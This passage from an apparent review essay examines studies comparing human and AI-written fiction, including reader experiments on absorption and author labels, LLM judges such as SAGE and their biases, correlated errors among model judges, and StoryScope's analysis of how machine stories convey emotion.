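Giving people and a model the same brief and collecting many stories from each avoids both problems. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) asked 100 German students to write a story "as entertaining as possible" in at most 400 words. Each student had a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman, and 50 minutes in a laboratory without internet access. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote stories on the same 100 subjects. The researchers randomly assigned one of the 200 stories to each of 380 German-speaking readers, and mentioned AI only after the readers had answered questions about their experience.

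Each story had about two readers, far too few to judge any one of them. But the result concerns 100 plots on each side instead of three. Readers answered on scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Student stories | GPT-3.5 stories | Cohen's d (positive favours students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 | 0.21 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 | −0.04 |
| Appreciation | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.00 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 | −0.06 |
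| "Written by a professional writer" | 3.34 | 3.28 | 0.04 |

Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant, and just barely. A d of 0.21 means the average reader of a student story was more absorbed than about 58 percent of readers of machine stories, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The plausible range for d ran from 0.01 to 0.41. The researchers had planned to compare four measures of the readers' experience, and the difference would not have been significant at a threshold adjusted for four tests.

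The researchers had expected the students' stories to produce more varied reactions than the machine's, since amateur writers differ in skill. No measure showed such a difference. Students on one degree course may write more alike than amateurs in general.

Appel and colleagues also used a program that counts words by category to look for the source of the gap in transportation. Personal pronouns made up 11.4 percent of the words in the student stories and 8.9 percent in the machine ones. First-person pronouns differed most, at 2.8 against 0.2 percent, which fits a model that almost never uses a first-person narrator. Each extra percentage point of pronouns was associated with about 0.07 points more transportation, so the 2.5-point gap in pronouns corresponds to about 0.18 points, most of the 0.25-point gap in transportation. Appel and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's style gave readers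 fewer chances to take a character's point of view.

That explanation is appealing because it connects absorption with interiority, but it is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The researchers randomly assigned readers to stories but did not randomly vary the pronouns, so a student who chose to write as "I" may also have written more vividly in other ways. Length could also explain the result. The student stories averaged 406 words and the machine's 318, with almost no overlap, so it is very hard to tell whether readers were responding to the author or to the extra words. The estimated effect of length was nearly as large as that of pronouns, but much too uncertain to count as a finding. Comparing versions of a single story with more and fewer pronouns would be a better test of the pronoun explanation.

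ChatGPT's stories were more absorbing than the human ones at Villanova and slightly less absorbing than the students' at Würzburg. Other experiments also had mixed results. Chu and Liu, who describe their work in The Conversation, found that human stories transported readers more, regardless of how the stories were labeled. Raffloer and Green (2025), whom Appel and colleagues cite, found that readers enjoyed machine-written romance and science fiction more than graduate students' stories. GPT-3.5 was an old model by the time Appel and colleagues published their results, which may partly explain its weak results. But the Villanova and Würzburg experiments differed in the number and choice of stories as well as the model, and the Villanova machine stories drew on human originals.

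### What an author label does

The results for labels are much more consistent. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave 325 people the same piece of contemporary fiction, and those told that an AI wrote it were less transported than those told that a person did. In a second experiment with 489 people, the label had the same effect for contemporary fiction but made no difference for science fiction. Appel and colleagues later put the effects at d = 0.45 and 0.44. At that size, the average reader who was told that a person wrote the story was more transported than about 67 percent of those told that an AI did.

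In the Würzburg comparison, the label had about twice the effect of the text's real author, but at Villanova the text had at least twice the effect of the label. It isn't safe to generalize about which matters more, because the size of the text effect depends on which texts the researchers picked.

Readers' bias against writing they believe is by AI is hard to remove. Justin Berg, a management professor, ran a series of experiments with writing samples from ChatGPT. His team tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but "nothing reliably reduced the bias", he says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Readers in Chu and Liu's experiments also marked down stories they believed were written by AI, whether or not they were, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written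 by AI* (2024).

*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* tested personal stories rather than fiction. Participants felt more empathy for other people's stories than for stories ChatGPT had generated in advance (d = 0.24), and the gap widened to 0.60 when the researchers told them who wrote each story. When ChatGPT instead wrote a new story based on the participant's own, participants empathised more with ChatGPT's story (d = 0.47). Disclosure removed most of that lead, leaving averages of 4.02 for ChatGPT and 3.93 for people, too close to show a clear difference. Starting from the reader's own experience gives a model an obvious advantage that has little to do with skill at inventing a character.

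### What readers feel, say and do

If readers report less transportation when a story is labeled as AI-written, a questionnaire can't show whether the label changed their reading or only their report of it. Readers supply much of a story's coherence and feeling, and they may not bother to fill a gap if they believe nobody meant anything by it. In that case, an AI label would hurt a story like "Hills Like White Elephants", which depends on the reader working out what is wrong, more than a story that spells everything out. Alternatively, readers may be about as absorbed as they would be without the label but reluctant to admit it, because they think fiction ought to come from a human being.

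Reed Johnson's *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could spend time and money on a story. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* identifies the story as ChatGPT 4's work in the style of the American author Jason Brown. People said they preferred human work, but most invested as much time and money when the story was labelled as AI-written as when it was labelled as human-written. Their stated preference therefore seems to be partly a judgment about what deserves to exist, or whom they want to reward, which needn't affect their behaviour while reading. Reading time is a crude measure, though, because a bored reader can take as long as a gripped one to finish a short story.

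Readers who are told nothing about a story's author still form suspicions about whether it was AI. In the Würzburg experiment, readers who suspected AI more strongly tended to report being less absorbed in the story (a correlation of −0.18) and to think the writer less professional (−0.43). The question about AI came last, after readers had rated their absorption. At least some of them probably suspected AI because they found the story dull, so prejudice against AI probably doesn't fully explain the correlations.

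### Who can spot machine prose

Sears and Weisberg ran two further experiments in which 905 adults read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other, and the researchers conclude that readers did no better than chance. But if every answer was a choice between two authors, chance is 50 percent, and a few hundred people guessing blindly would almost never score as low as 39 percent. Readers who score reliably below chance have noticed a difference between the stories but matched the stories to the wrong authors. They may have assumed that the clearer and better-liked story was the human one.

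In the Villanova study, people who rated their own expertise with AI highly guessed authorship more accurately. Expertise in fiction did not help, and Weisberg told Il Foglio that readers with a literary background were less accurate. In the Würzburg study, readers rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that a program had written their story. The averages were 4.52 for machine stories and 4.23 for student ones, a difference that chance could explain. Heavy chatbot users rated machine stories 0.56 of a point higher than student ones, while light users gave both the same score. The test of whether chatbot use mattered fell just short of statistical significance, so the result is consistent with the Villanova finding but would be weak evidence alone.

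Fans of a genre aren't necessarily better at identifying AI stories in it. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess its origin. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. The participants were self-selected, so this was not a controlled experiment, but they presumably read more fantasy than most people and were trying to spot the AI stories.

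These scores are surprisingly low compared with the 81 percent that non-experts achieved on five-sentence stories. The most likely reason is practice, because those non-experts read several stories based on each set of words, while the Villanova readers had far fewer chances to notice a pattern. Practice would also explain why chatbot users do better than keen readers of fiction, who may never have seen ten machine stories in a row.

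### Absorption and liking as evidence of complexity

A chase scene can absorb readers even if its characters have no inner life. Transportation scales measure whether readers were mentally involved and had a vivid image of the characters, which is weak evidence of whether a character felt two things at once or could tell shame from guilt. Readers also don't seem to judge transportation, enjoyment and appreciation very separately. In the Würzburg answers, transportation correlated at 0.70 with enjoyment and 0.69 with appreciation, so people who liked a story tended to rate it highly on all three.

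Appreciation is the measure closest to depth, since one of its items is whether the text was thought-provoking. Students and GPT-3.5 tied at 3.59 on appreciation, below the middle of the scale. These low scores are unsurprising, since the task was to write something entertaining in 400 words.

A more serious problem is that the same quality can make a story more absorbing and less complex. Sears and Weisberg think the machine stories did well because they were clearer and stated their themes more openly, while the human stories left readers to infer the meaning from characters and events. An outside psychologist, Cameron Jones of Stony Brook University, suggests in Il Foglio that the models do well because they learn to be average, inoffensive and agreeable to nearly everyone. Professional judges in the New Yorker comparison complained about this openness when characters explained their feelings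 to each other in full.

If the woman in Hemingway's story said, "I'm frightened that you'll leave me whether I have the operation or not," a reader who had missed the subject of the conversation could follow it, and might well report being more involved. But the story would lose the gap between her saying "I feel fine" and what she feels, and neither a transportation scale nor a quality rating measures that loss.

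If the pronoun result holds up, absorption does reflect something about inner life, since readers were more absorbed when a story put them closer to someone's point of view. But a count of "I" and "me" can't distinguish the husband who narrates Carver's "Cathedral", who has little self-knowledge, from a narrator who understands his own feelings in detail.

Questions about the character would be a more direct test. Researchers could ask readers of "Hills Like White Elephants" whether the woman wants the operation, and which line made them think so. If most of them answered that she agrees to it but does not want it, and pointed to "Because I don't care about me", the story would have conveyed a mixed feeling, whether or not they enjoyed it. Asking the same questions about machine-written stories would show whether those stories also convey mixed feelings.

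## Scores given by language models

Asking people what a character feels, and which line made them think so, is slow. A model judge (a language model that scores stories in place of human readers) can check hundreds of stories for mixed feelings or access to a character's mind at little cost. Wang and Zhou built the scoring system SAGE to do this for published literature and machine-written fiction side by side.

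### How SAGE scores a story

SAGE (Systematic Assessment of Generative Excellence) divides literary quality into six layers. The lower three cover vocabulary, structure and themes. Ordinary programs could measure these, and the researchers have left them for later. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scores the upper three, which cover how a story represents culture and power, how it represents emotion and the mind, and how deeply it engages with questions of existence. Each layer has four qualities, scored from 1 to 5.

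The emotional layer covers affective complexity, interiority, emotional granularity and emotional-narrative coherence. A May 2026 version of Wang and Zhou's paper adds some rules for scoring them. Mixed feelings count even when a story expresses them quietly, and a story can distinguish similar feelings, such as resentment and disappointment, through behaviour as well as by naming them. Sentimentality and melodrama lower the coherence score.

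Scoring takes five rounds:

1. The judge picks out relevant passages, scores the four qualities, cites evidence and states how confident it is.
2. It reviews its answer for bias. In the emotional layer, this means checking whether it has applied Western norms about how people show feeling.
3. It checks that cultural or philosophical merits haven't crept into the emotional scores.
4. It re-examines the evidence, and where this is thin it lowers its confidence but leaves the scores alone.
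5. It gives final scores.

A second evaluator then scores the same story in a single pass, without seeing the first one's results. Wang and Zhou count the two scores as agreeing if they differ by less than half a point.

The judge evaluates every story under two conditions. In one, it gets the text without a title or author. In the other, it gets only the title and author and is prompted to reconstruct what critics think of the work.

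The corpus has 100 stories. Fifty are canonical works published between 1835 and 1990, by authors such as Chekhov, Kafka, Joyce and Woolf. Thirty are pulp stories from magazines like *Weird Tales* and *Black Mask*, and twenty are by language models. Each story is evaluated on three layers under two conditions, for a total of 600 evaluations.

### The size of the emotional gap

The averages, with standard deviations in brackets, put machine stories last on every layer:

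| Layer | Canonical | Pulp | Machine | Cohen's d, canonical against machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 4.15 (0.31) | 4.04 (0.24) | 3.36 (0.59) | 1.68 |
| Cultural | 3.96 (0.41) | 3.83 (0.36) | 2.55 (0.62) | 2.68 |
| Existential | 3.95 (0.57) | 3.68 (0.56) | 2.59 (0.57) | 2.40 |

Wang and Zhou conclude that machine fiction "approaches human levels" in emotion, and that the gap in cultural and philosophical depth is about twice as large. They argue that this is because models can learn emotional patterns from examples, whereas cultural and philosophical depth require a writer to take a stance.

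The gap in emotional scores is 4.15 − 3.36 = 0.79 points. The squares of the two standard deviations are 0.096 and 0.348, which average 0.222, and the square root of that average gives a typical spread of 0.47. Dividing the gap by the spread gives an effect size (d) of 1.68. This method gives the 20 machine stories as much weight as the 50 canonical ones. Weighting by group size, as many textbooks do, would reduce the spread to about 0.41 and raise d to about 1.9.

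Both figures are very large. If the scores follow bell curves, the average canonical story outscores about 91 percent of the machine stories, and the average machine story falls below more than 99 percent of the canonical ones. The gap between machine and pulp stories is 0.68 points (d of about 1.5). Machine stories come closer to human ones in emotion than in the other layers, but a d of 1.68 is too large to describe as "approaches human levels". The claim that the other gaps are double is also overstated, since they are 1.7 to 1.8 times as large in points and 1.4 to 1.6 times as large in units of d.

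The published tables average the four emotional qualities, so they can't show whether the machine stories fell short in interiority, granularity or something else. Averaging also favors stories that explain everybody's feelings moderately well over restrained fiction. Wang and Zhou label Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" high on two of the four qualities and low on the other two. If "high" means 4.5 and "low" means 2, it averages 3.25, which is below the machine average of 3.36.

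The judge also does not clearly separate canonical from pulp fiction. Wang and Zhou report no statistically significant difference on any layer, although the May version of their paper called the same differences significant. For emotion, a test that counts each story once gives a p-value of about 0.08, which supports the later claim. Pulp writers may have been good at emotion, since their readers paid for it. Or the judge's scores may not reflect what critics value in Chekhov. In that case, they distinguish the twenty machine stories from all the others but don't measure emotional depth very finely.

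### Weak models and short stories

The twenty machine stories can't represent current models. Versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama wrote them, and they come from a public collection that Wang and Zhou date to 2024. According to the developer lars76, in *Story Evaluation Dataset*, the collection covers 15 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which was small even for their time. The prompts were also simple, such as "write a story about X with n words".

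Wang and Zhou wanted both weak and strong machine stories, so they chose ten with high quality scores, five with average scores and five with low scores. They describe the scores as human evaluations, but lars76 lists four language models as the evaluators. The study therefore relies on language models both to select the machine stories and to score them. Deliberately including weak stories also lowers the machine average and widens the spread of scores, and a collection of fifty classics has no equivalent of the five low-scoring stories.

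Differences in length may add to the gap. Wang and Zhou say that every story in the corpus has between 2,000 and 8,000 words, but lars76 says the complete stories have about 1,000 to 2,000. If the second description is right, most of the machine stories were shorter than any of the human ones. SAGE's rubric requires extensive evidence for the top scores and describes weak stories as having sparse evidence, so a shorter story has fewer chances to earn points, even if it is just as good page for page.

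### Scoring a story from its title

Across all 100 stories, the emotional average was 3.98 when the judge had the text and 3.93 when it had only the title and author. Within each group of stories, including the machine-written ones, the two averages differed by at most 0.09 points. Wang and Zhou take this as evidence of robustness. They point out that the titles of the machine-written stories carried no literary information, so the judge could not have been recalling what critics had said about those stories.

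That argument makes the result harder to explain. A judge that sees only an uninformative title has nothing to base a score on. If it still gives about the same score as it does after reading the story, then perhaps what it read contributed little to either score. The similarity between the scores would not show that the scoring is robust.

The match has at least three possible explanations. The judge may give unfamiliar work scores close to a default. The identifier may have revealed that a machine wrote the story, for example by naming Mistral as the author, and the judge may have scored it as typical machine fiction. Or the two averages may match by coincidence. Suppose the judge gave all twenty stories 3.4 from their titles, and between 2.4 and 4.4 from their texts. Both averages could be 3.4 even though the judge was responding to the text. Comparing the two scores story by story would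 distinguish these cases. Wang and Zhou have made all 600 evaluations public, so this comparison is possible.

Telling a language model who wrote a passage can change its judgment. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and paired them with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked 13 models which passage in each pair matched the style better. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4 percent of the time. This fell to 29.8 percent when the passages were correctly labeled as human-written or AI-written, and rose to 64.1 percent when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels made a difference of 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 points for 556 people given the same task. The study tested style-matching, so the effect on emotional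 scores may be a different size.

Removing the names from canonical stories doesn't necessarily stop a model from recognizing them. GPT-5-mini was almost certainly trained on "The Metamorphosis" and a great deal of criticism about it, and the opening sentence alone identifies the story. SAGE's prompt tells the judge not to use prior knowledge, but nobody can check whether the judge followed that instruction. Unpublished stories by accomplished writers would be a better test.

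The published averages also seem to mix the two conditions. Weighting the three emotional averages by the number of stories gives (50 × 4.15 + 30 × 4.04 + 20 × 3.36) ÷ 100 = 3.96, which is the average of both conditions together, not the 3.98 from the texts alone. So half of the evaluations behind the machine stories' 3.36 apparently come from a judge that was given no story. This changes the averages little, because the conditions gave such similar results, but evaluations made without the text are an odd basis for a claim about how well it conveys emotion.

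### What the agreement figures measure

Wang and Zhou report that 98.8 percent of scores were stable, meaning that they changed by less than 0.3 between the fourth and fifth rounds. The judge can't change scores in the fourth round and is told in the fifth to consolidate what it has already written, so a high stability figure is almost guaranteed. Wang and Zhou also report that the two evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time. Both evaluators are GPT-5-mini, so their agreement shows only that the model gives similar answers when asked twice.

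To check the scores with a different model, Wang and Zhou had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet score 30 of the stories. The two models' scores correlated least on the emotional layer, at 0.64, compared with 0.81 for culture and 0.80 for existential questions. Their emotional scores differed by 0.62 points on average, not much less than the 0.79-point gap between canonical and machine fiction. The models' rankings matched better (a rank correlation of 0.75), so the claim that one group of stories outranks another is safer than any particular score.

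Scoring several qualities together can also make a judge look more discerning than it is. Round one of SAGE asks for all four emotional scores at once. In a separate project described below, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that asking for many scores at once made them rise and fall together, so that a fluent story also got high marks for originality (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*). They switched to requesting each score separately. Even with separate evaluations, SAGE's average scores for the three layers correlate between 0.65 and 0.68, which could mean that good stories tend to be good in every way or that a general impression of a story affects all its scores.

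Wang and Zhou acknowledge that agreement between models is not agreement with literary critics, so they also test SAGE on 15 pairs of stories in which critics clearly rate one above the other. SAGE put 13 pairs in the expected order, including all five on the emotional layer. Five out of five would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, so this is some evidence for the emotional scores. But GPT-5-mini could have learned the stories' critical reputations in training, and with five pairs it's hard to say more.

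### Another judge, the opposite verdict

Tutone and colleagues took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 by five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The machine stories were 200 to 500 words long. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored every story for creativity and ten related qualities without being told who wrote it, and 115 people rated the same stories. "Value", in the table below, covers whether a story is enriching, interesting or emotionally engaging, so it is the measure closest to emotional depth.

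| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge gave every machine story full marks for value and creativity, although the stories came from five different companies' models. It scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. Readers' scores differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and were higher for the machine stories on both.

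The judge did little better at ranking the human stories against each other. The rank correlation with readers' scores was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' ratings may partly explain these weak correlations. Each story had only about two readers, too few for a stable average, and no judge can predict ratings that mostly reflect individual taste. About nine in ten readers were native Italian speakers, and Google's Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian. Some readers may therefore have compared machine-written stories with machine-translated human ones, which would reduce any difference in style.

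Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for machine prose. Llama 3.3 70B is also one of the four models whose scores Wang and Zhou used to sort their machine stories into tiers, but those stories' average scores ranged from 2.56 to 3.78, far from full marks. The models that wrote them were weaker and the questions were different, and either could explain the lower scores.

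SAGE's judge ranked machine fiction lowest, while Llama ranked it highest. The choice of stories explains part of this difference, because SAGE's judge compared small models with Joyce and Llama compared GPT-5.2 with Reddit stories. It doesn't explain all of it, since the EQ-Bench judge scored leading models above published fiction. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the newer judges Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 also ranked model-written sections of academic papers above good sections by human experts.

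### An audit of a depth judge

The usual reason for trusting a language model's scores is that they have agreed with human readers' ratings. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested four models as judges of their Psychological Depth Scale, and none was best on every component. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a better judge built from the same 97 stories and student ratings, and tests it on new stories.

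The researchers tried several configurations of Llama and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, varying the number of example ratings in the prompt and whether the model reasoned in writing before scoring. For each of the scale's five components, they kept the configuration that best matched the students. The combined judge had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the students' ratings, compared with about 0.51 for GPT-4o without examples. The researchers warn that the 0.65 figure overstates the agreement, because they calculated it on the same stories they used to choose the configurations.

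The new stories came from models that are closer in quality. The researchers collected 20 premises and had both models in each of three pairings write a story of 400 to 600 words from every premise, making 60 pairs of stories. Each pairing included one reasoning model, a type that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Two pairings compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, one with GPT-5 at its default settings and the other with its reasoning effort set to high. The third compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model its developers trained further to produce R1.

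Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read all 60 pairs without knowing who wrote the stories. For each pair, they chose the better story on each of the five components and then overall. Ties were not allowed. The judge scored each story separately, and the story with the higher average over the five components won.

| Pairing | Readers' overall votes for the reasoning model | Pairs the judge awarded to the reasoning model | Reasoning model's average lead in the judge's scores |
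|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, default effort, against GPT-4o | 84 of 140 (60.0%) | 20 of 20 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 88 of 140 (62.9%) | 20 of 20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 60 of 140 (42.9%) | 19 of 20 | 0.21 |
| All pairs | 232 of 420 (55.2%) | 59 of 60 | 0.41 |

The readers hardly agreed. Their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, compared with 0.72 for the students who rated the original stories. Agreement was highest for empathy (0.19) and lowest for narrative complexity (0.02). One reader chose the reasoning model in 80 percent of pairs and another in 37 percent. The readers weren't obviously careless, since half of the pairs took a reader more than five minutes, and all seven chose the better story when the difference was clear, as in a pair about a robot that had killed someone. The researchers think readers weighted the components differently,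 but can't rule out fatigue or forced choices between stories that a reader liked equally.

The figures of 59 out of 60 and 55.2 percent are less contradictory than they look, because the first counts pairs and the second counts votes. If 60 percent of readers preferred the GPT-5 story in every pair, a judge that correctly predicted the majority would choose GPT-5 every time. A lead of a tenth of a point in the judge's scores also counts as a full win. GPT-5's 40 wins out of 40 are therefore compatible with a judge that detected a real but mild preference.

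The judge's verdicts on the DeepSeek pairs are harder to defend. It chose R1 in 19 of 20, while most of the readers' overall votes went to V3. These results aren't quite comparable, because the judge's verdict averages five components and the readers' overall vote was a separate question. Averaging the readers' votes on the same five components gives R1 about 52 percent, so readers were evenly split while the judge chose R1 almost every time. The judge was responding to a consistent difference between the two models, but not one that readers consistently preferred.

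In one pair, the judge chose GPT-5's story, while five of the seven readers preferred GPT-4o's. Both stories had to hide something from the reader until the end. GPT-5 wrote a monologue addressed to a woman packing up her old home, and its last line, "I am the house," reveals the narrator. GPT-4o wrote about Lucy, who drifts through breakfast and the garden with a photograph in her pocket until she whispers "Happy birthday, Jamie" to her dead brother. All seven readers chose Lucy's story for empathy and six chose it for stirring emotion, but most chose GPT-5's for engagement and narrative complexity. The judge scored GPT-5 higher on all five components, including empathy (5.00 against 4.90).

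Lucy's story is the more conventional of the two, and one reader called it "a bit on the nose". A critic might well agree with the judge about which is better written. But the scale measures readers' empathy, so the seven readers' ratings count for more than the model's.

### What sentence length explains

The researchers looked for surface features that might be affecting the judge's scores. The strongest link was with sentence length. Across the 120 stories, those with longer average sentences tended to get lower engagement scores (r = −0.70). Sentence length had weaker correlations with the other components, from −0.43 for stirring emotion to −0.09 for narrative complexity. Stories with more varied vocabulary also tended to score slightly lower. The reasoning models wrote shorter sentences on average, which would tend to raise their scores from such a judge.

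Readers' choices also followed sentence length, so the judge may not simply have mistaken short sentences for depth. The shorter the reasoning model's sentences were compared with its rival's, the more readers preferred its story (r = −0.59 across all pairs). Short sentences may be more engaging, or GPT-5 may combine them with other qualities that both the judge and the readers liked.

Sentence length also doesn't explain the judge's strangest result, its choice of R1 over V3 in 19 pairs out of 20, because the two models wrote sentences of similar length. Familiar phrasing probably doesn't explain it either, since the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama than their rivals' were. Scoring versions of a single story rewritten with longer and shorter sentences would properly test the sentence-length explanation.

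### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

All five configurations in the audit favoured the reasoning models, in 78 to 96 percent of comparisons once ties were split. Checking only whether the judges agreed would have revealed no problem. But agreement measures reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same answer, and not validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. For example, two programs that scored interiority by counting the word "felt" would agree perfectly on every story, but both would give Hemingway's characters low scores because he often conveys feelings without naming them.

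Agreement among judges is good evidence of validity only if their errors are independent. If nine people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors because they learned from the same textbook, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

Model judges behave more like the second group. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items for which 100 people had already given answers. He measured how strongly the models' errors coincided, which gave an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula then converts the number of judges, k, and that correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

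k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Because their errors were correlated, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. By the same formula, an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 91 percent of the time, and the full panel did no better than its best member.

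In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. Better judges may therefore be less independent of one another. Questions about fiction often lack the widely accepted answers that those questions have, so the rate of shared errors may differ. The causes are probably the same, since developers train their models on overlapping text and tune them towards similar preferences. In the audit, three of the five configurations were the same Llama model with different prompts, and SAGE's two evaluators are the same model with different instructions.

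The audit also shows how a judge with a good record can fail on new material. The 97 original stories varied so widely in quality that a judge could reach a correlation of 0.65 by telling competent stories from broken ones. That skill doesn't help it choose between two competent stories, which is what most of the interesting questions about current models require. The researchers recommend checking a judge against human readers on the kind of stories it will score. SAGE has not been checked this way, and Tutone and colleagues' judge failed such a check.

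Some researchers train or tune judges on human preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of stories from Reddit, nearly 44,000 to train specialised judges and another 2,480 to test them. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the leading models of the time performed close to chance at picking the better piece of writing, and a judge trained on professional writers' edits did much better. Each judge learns the taste of the people whose preferences it was trained on, whether Reddit users or professional writers, so the disagreement between lay and expert readers carries over to the judges.

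*Aligning Autoresearch* adjusted its scoring criteria on a set of expert-written papers until the judge ranked human sections above machine ones, and the new ranking held on papers kept out of the tuning. Such a judge could help train a model to write better. But its verdict that experts write better than machines can't count as independent evidence, because the criteria were chosen to produce that verdict.

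## How machine stories present feeling and character

Scores for depth or creativity depend on somebody's taste, or on a model's imitation of it. Researchers can avoid some of that subjectivity by asking what stories contain, such as whether the plot has flashbacks or whether the narrator says outright that a character is afraid. The answers can show what people and models habitually do, though not which story is better. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) applies 304 such questions to 61,608 stories.

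### Building the comparison

The human stories came from anthologies in Books3, a large and legally contested collection of digitised books, so an editor had chosen each one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each of the 10,272 stories into a prompt of up to 120 words for writing a similar one. The prompts name a character or setting, convey the theme and mood, and end with a target length. Five models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The human and machine stories together average about 4,750 words, roughly ten times the length of the stories that the UCLA students rated.

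The researchers used GPT-5.1 to propose the questions. It first turned 600 stories (the human version and five machine versions for each of 100 prompts) into outlines covering ten aspects, including characters, plot, setting and time. It then compared the six outlines for each prompt, without being told who or what had written each one, and proposed questions on which the versions differed. An early trial that used the full text instead of outlines produced questions mostly about style. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, some with yes-or-no answers and others with a scale from 1 to 5 or a choice of options. Because the questions target differences, the list leaves out much of what human and machine stories have in common.

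Gemini 3 Flash then read every story and answered the questions. Its answers barely changed over five runs (alpha of 0.90). To test their accuracy, two people answered 240 of the same questions about 12 stories. Gemini's agreement with them (kappa) was 0.91 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 between the two people. The test covered only 20 questions per story, so it supports the method in general better than any single finding about emotion.

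### What 93.2 percent means

Russell and colleagues trained a program to tell human stories from machine ones using only these answers. They left out 47 questions about style, such as sentence rhythm and figurative language. The program reached a macro-F1 of 93.2 percent on stories from prompts it had not seen.

F1 combines the share of a program's assignments to a group of stories that are correct with the share of the group's stories that the program correctly identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and machine stories. With five machine stories for every human one, a program that always answered "machine" would be right 83 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 45 percent because its F1 for human stories would be zero.

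Programs trained on the prose itself did better, at 99.7 percent or more, so questions about narrative aren't the easiest way to detect machine-written fiction. Still, the 93.2 percent shows that the models differ from published authors in more than word choice. Russell told 404 Media, in *AI fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad*, that the hope is to "separate human ideas from AI-generated ideas". Russell is an intern at Pangram, which sells AI detection and gave the project computing credits.

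How far human and machine stories differ in narrative depends on what counts as style. The researchers classed the density of sensory description and the way a story conveys emotion as narrative, though an editor might call both style. But a program given only the questions about plot still scored 74.5 percent at telling human stories from machine ones. With only the questions about characters, it scored 80.2 percent, more than with those on any other single aspect of narrative. The character questions include the one on which human and machine stories differ most.

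### Feeling through the body

That question asks how a story most commonly conveys its characters' emotions. Gemini had four options:

| Most common way of conveying emotion | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily sensations and metaphors | 38% | 81% |
| Naming the emotion | 29% | 8% |
| Behaviour, or left ambiguous | about 33% | about 11% |

The last row combines two options, and its figure is what remains after subtracting the other rows. All the figures count stories, not moments of feeling, so a story among the 81 percent may name many emotions, as long as it shows emotion through the body more often.

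An invented scene shows the difference. Ines has told her father that she visits her mother's care home every Sunday, but she hasn't been since spring. At the front desk, a nurse hands her the visitors' book. In the manner most common among machine stories, the scene might continue like this:

> Ines took the pen. Heat climbed her neck, and something cold turned over in her stomach. The corridor smelled of bleach and old lilies, and the light above the desk hummed as if it were about to give out.

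A narrator who names emotions might write:

> Ines took the pen. She had felt guilty about her mother for months, but this was shame, because the nurse had seen the dates and was being kind about it.

And one who relies on behaviour:

> Ines took the pen. The page was half empty. She turned to a new one and signed at the top.

The heat and the cold stomach could fit shame, anger, embarrassment or fear, though a reader who knows about the missed Sundays will probably settle on shame or guilt. The second version separates the two emotions and gives each a cause, which is a simple example of emotional granularity. The third leaves the reader to work out what Ines is hiding and from whom.

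Machine stories name fewer emotions, but this doesn't show that they are less emotionally precise. "Ines felt terrible" also names a feeling, and Gemini's options don't distinguish it from the careful version. Bodily detail can be precise if the writer picks a sensation that fits only one situation. The figures do show that the models favour a style that makes precision harder, since a tight chest can go with almost any unpleasant feeling.

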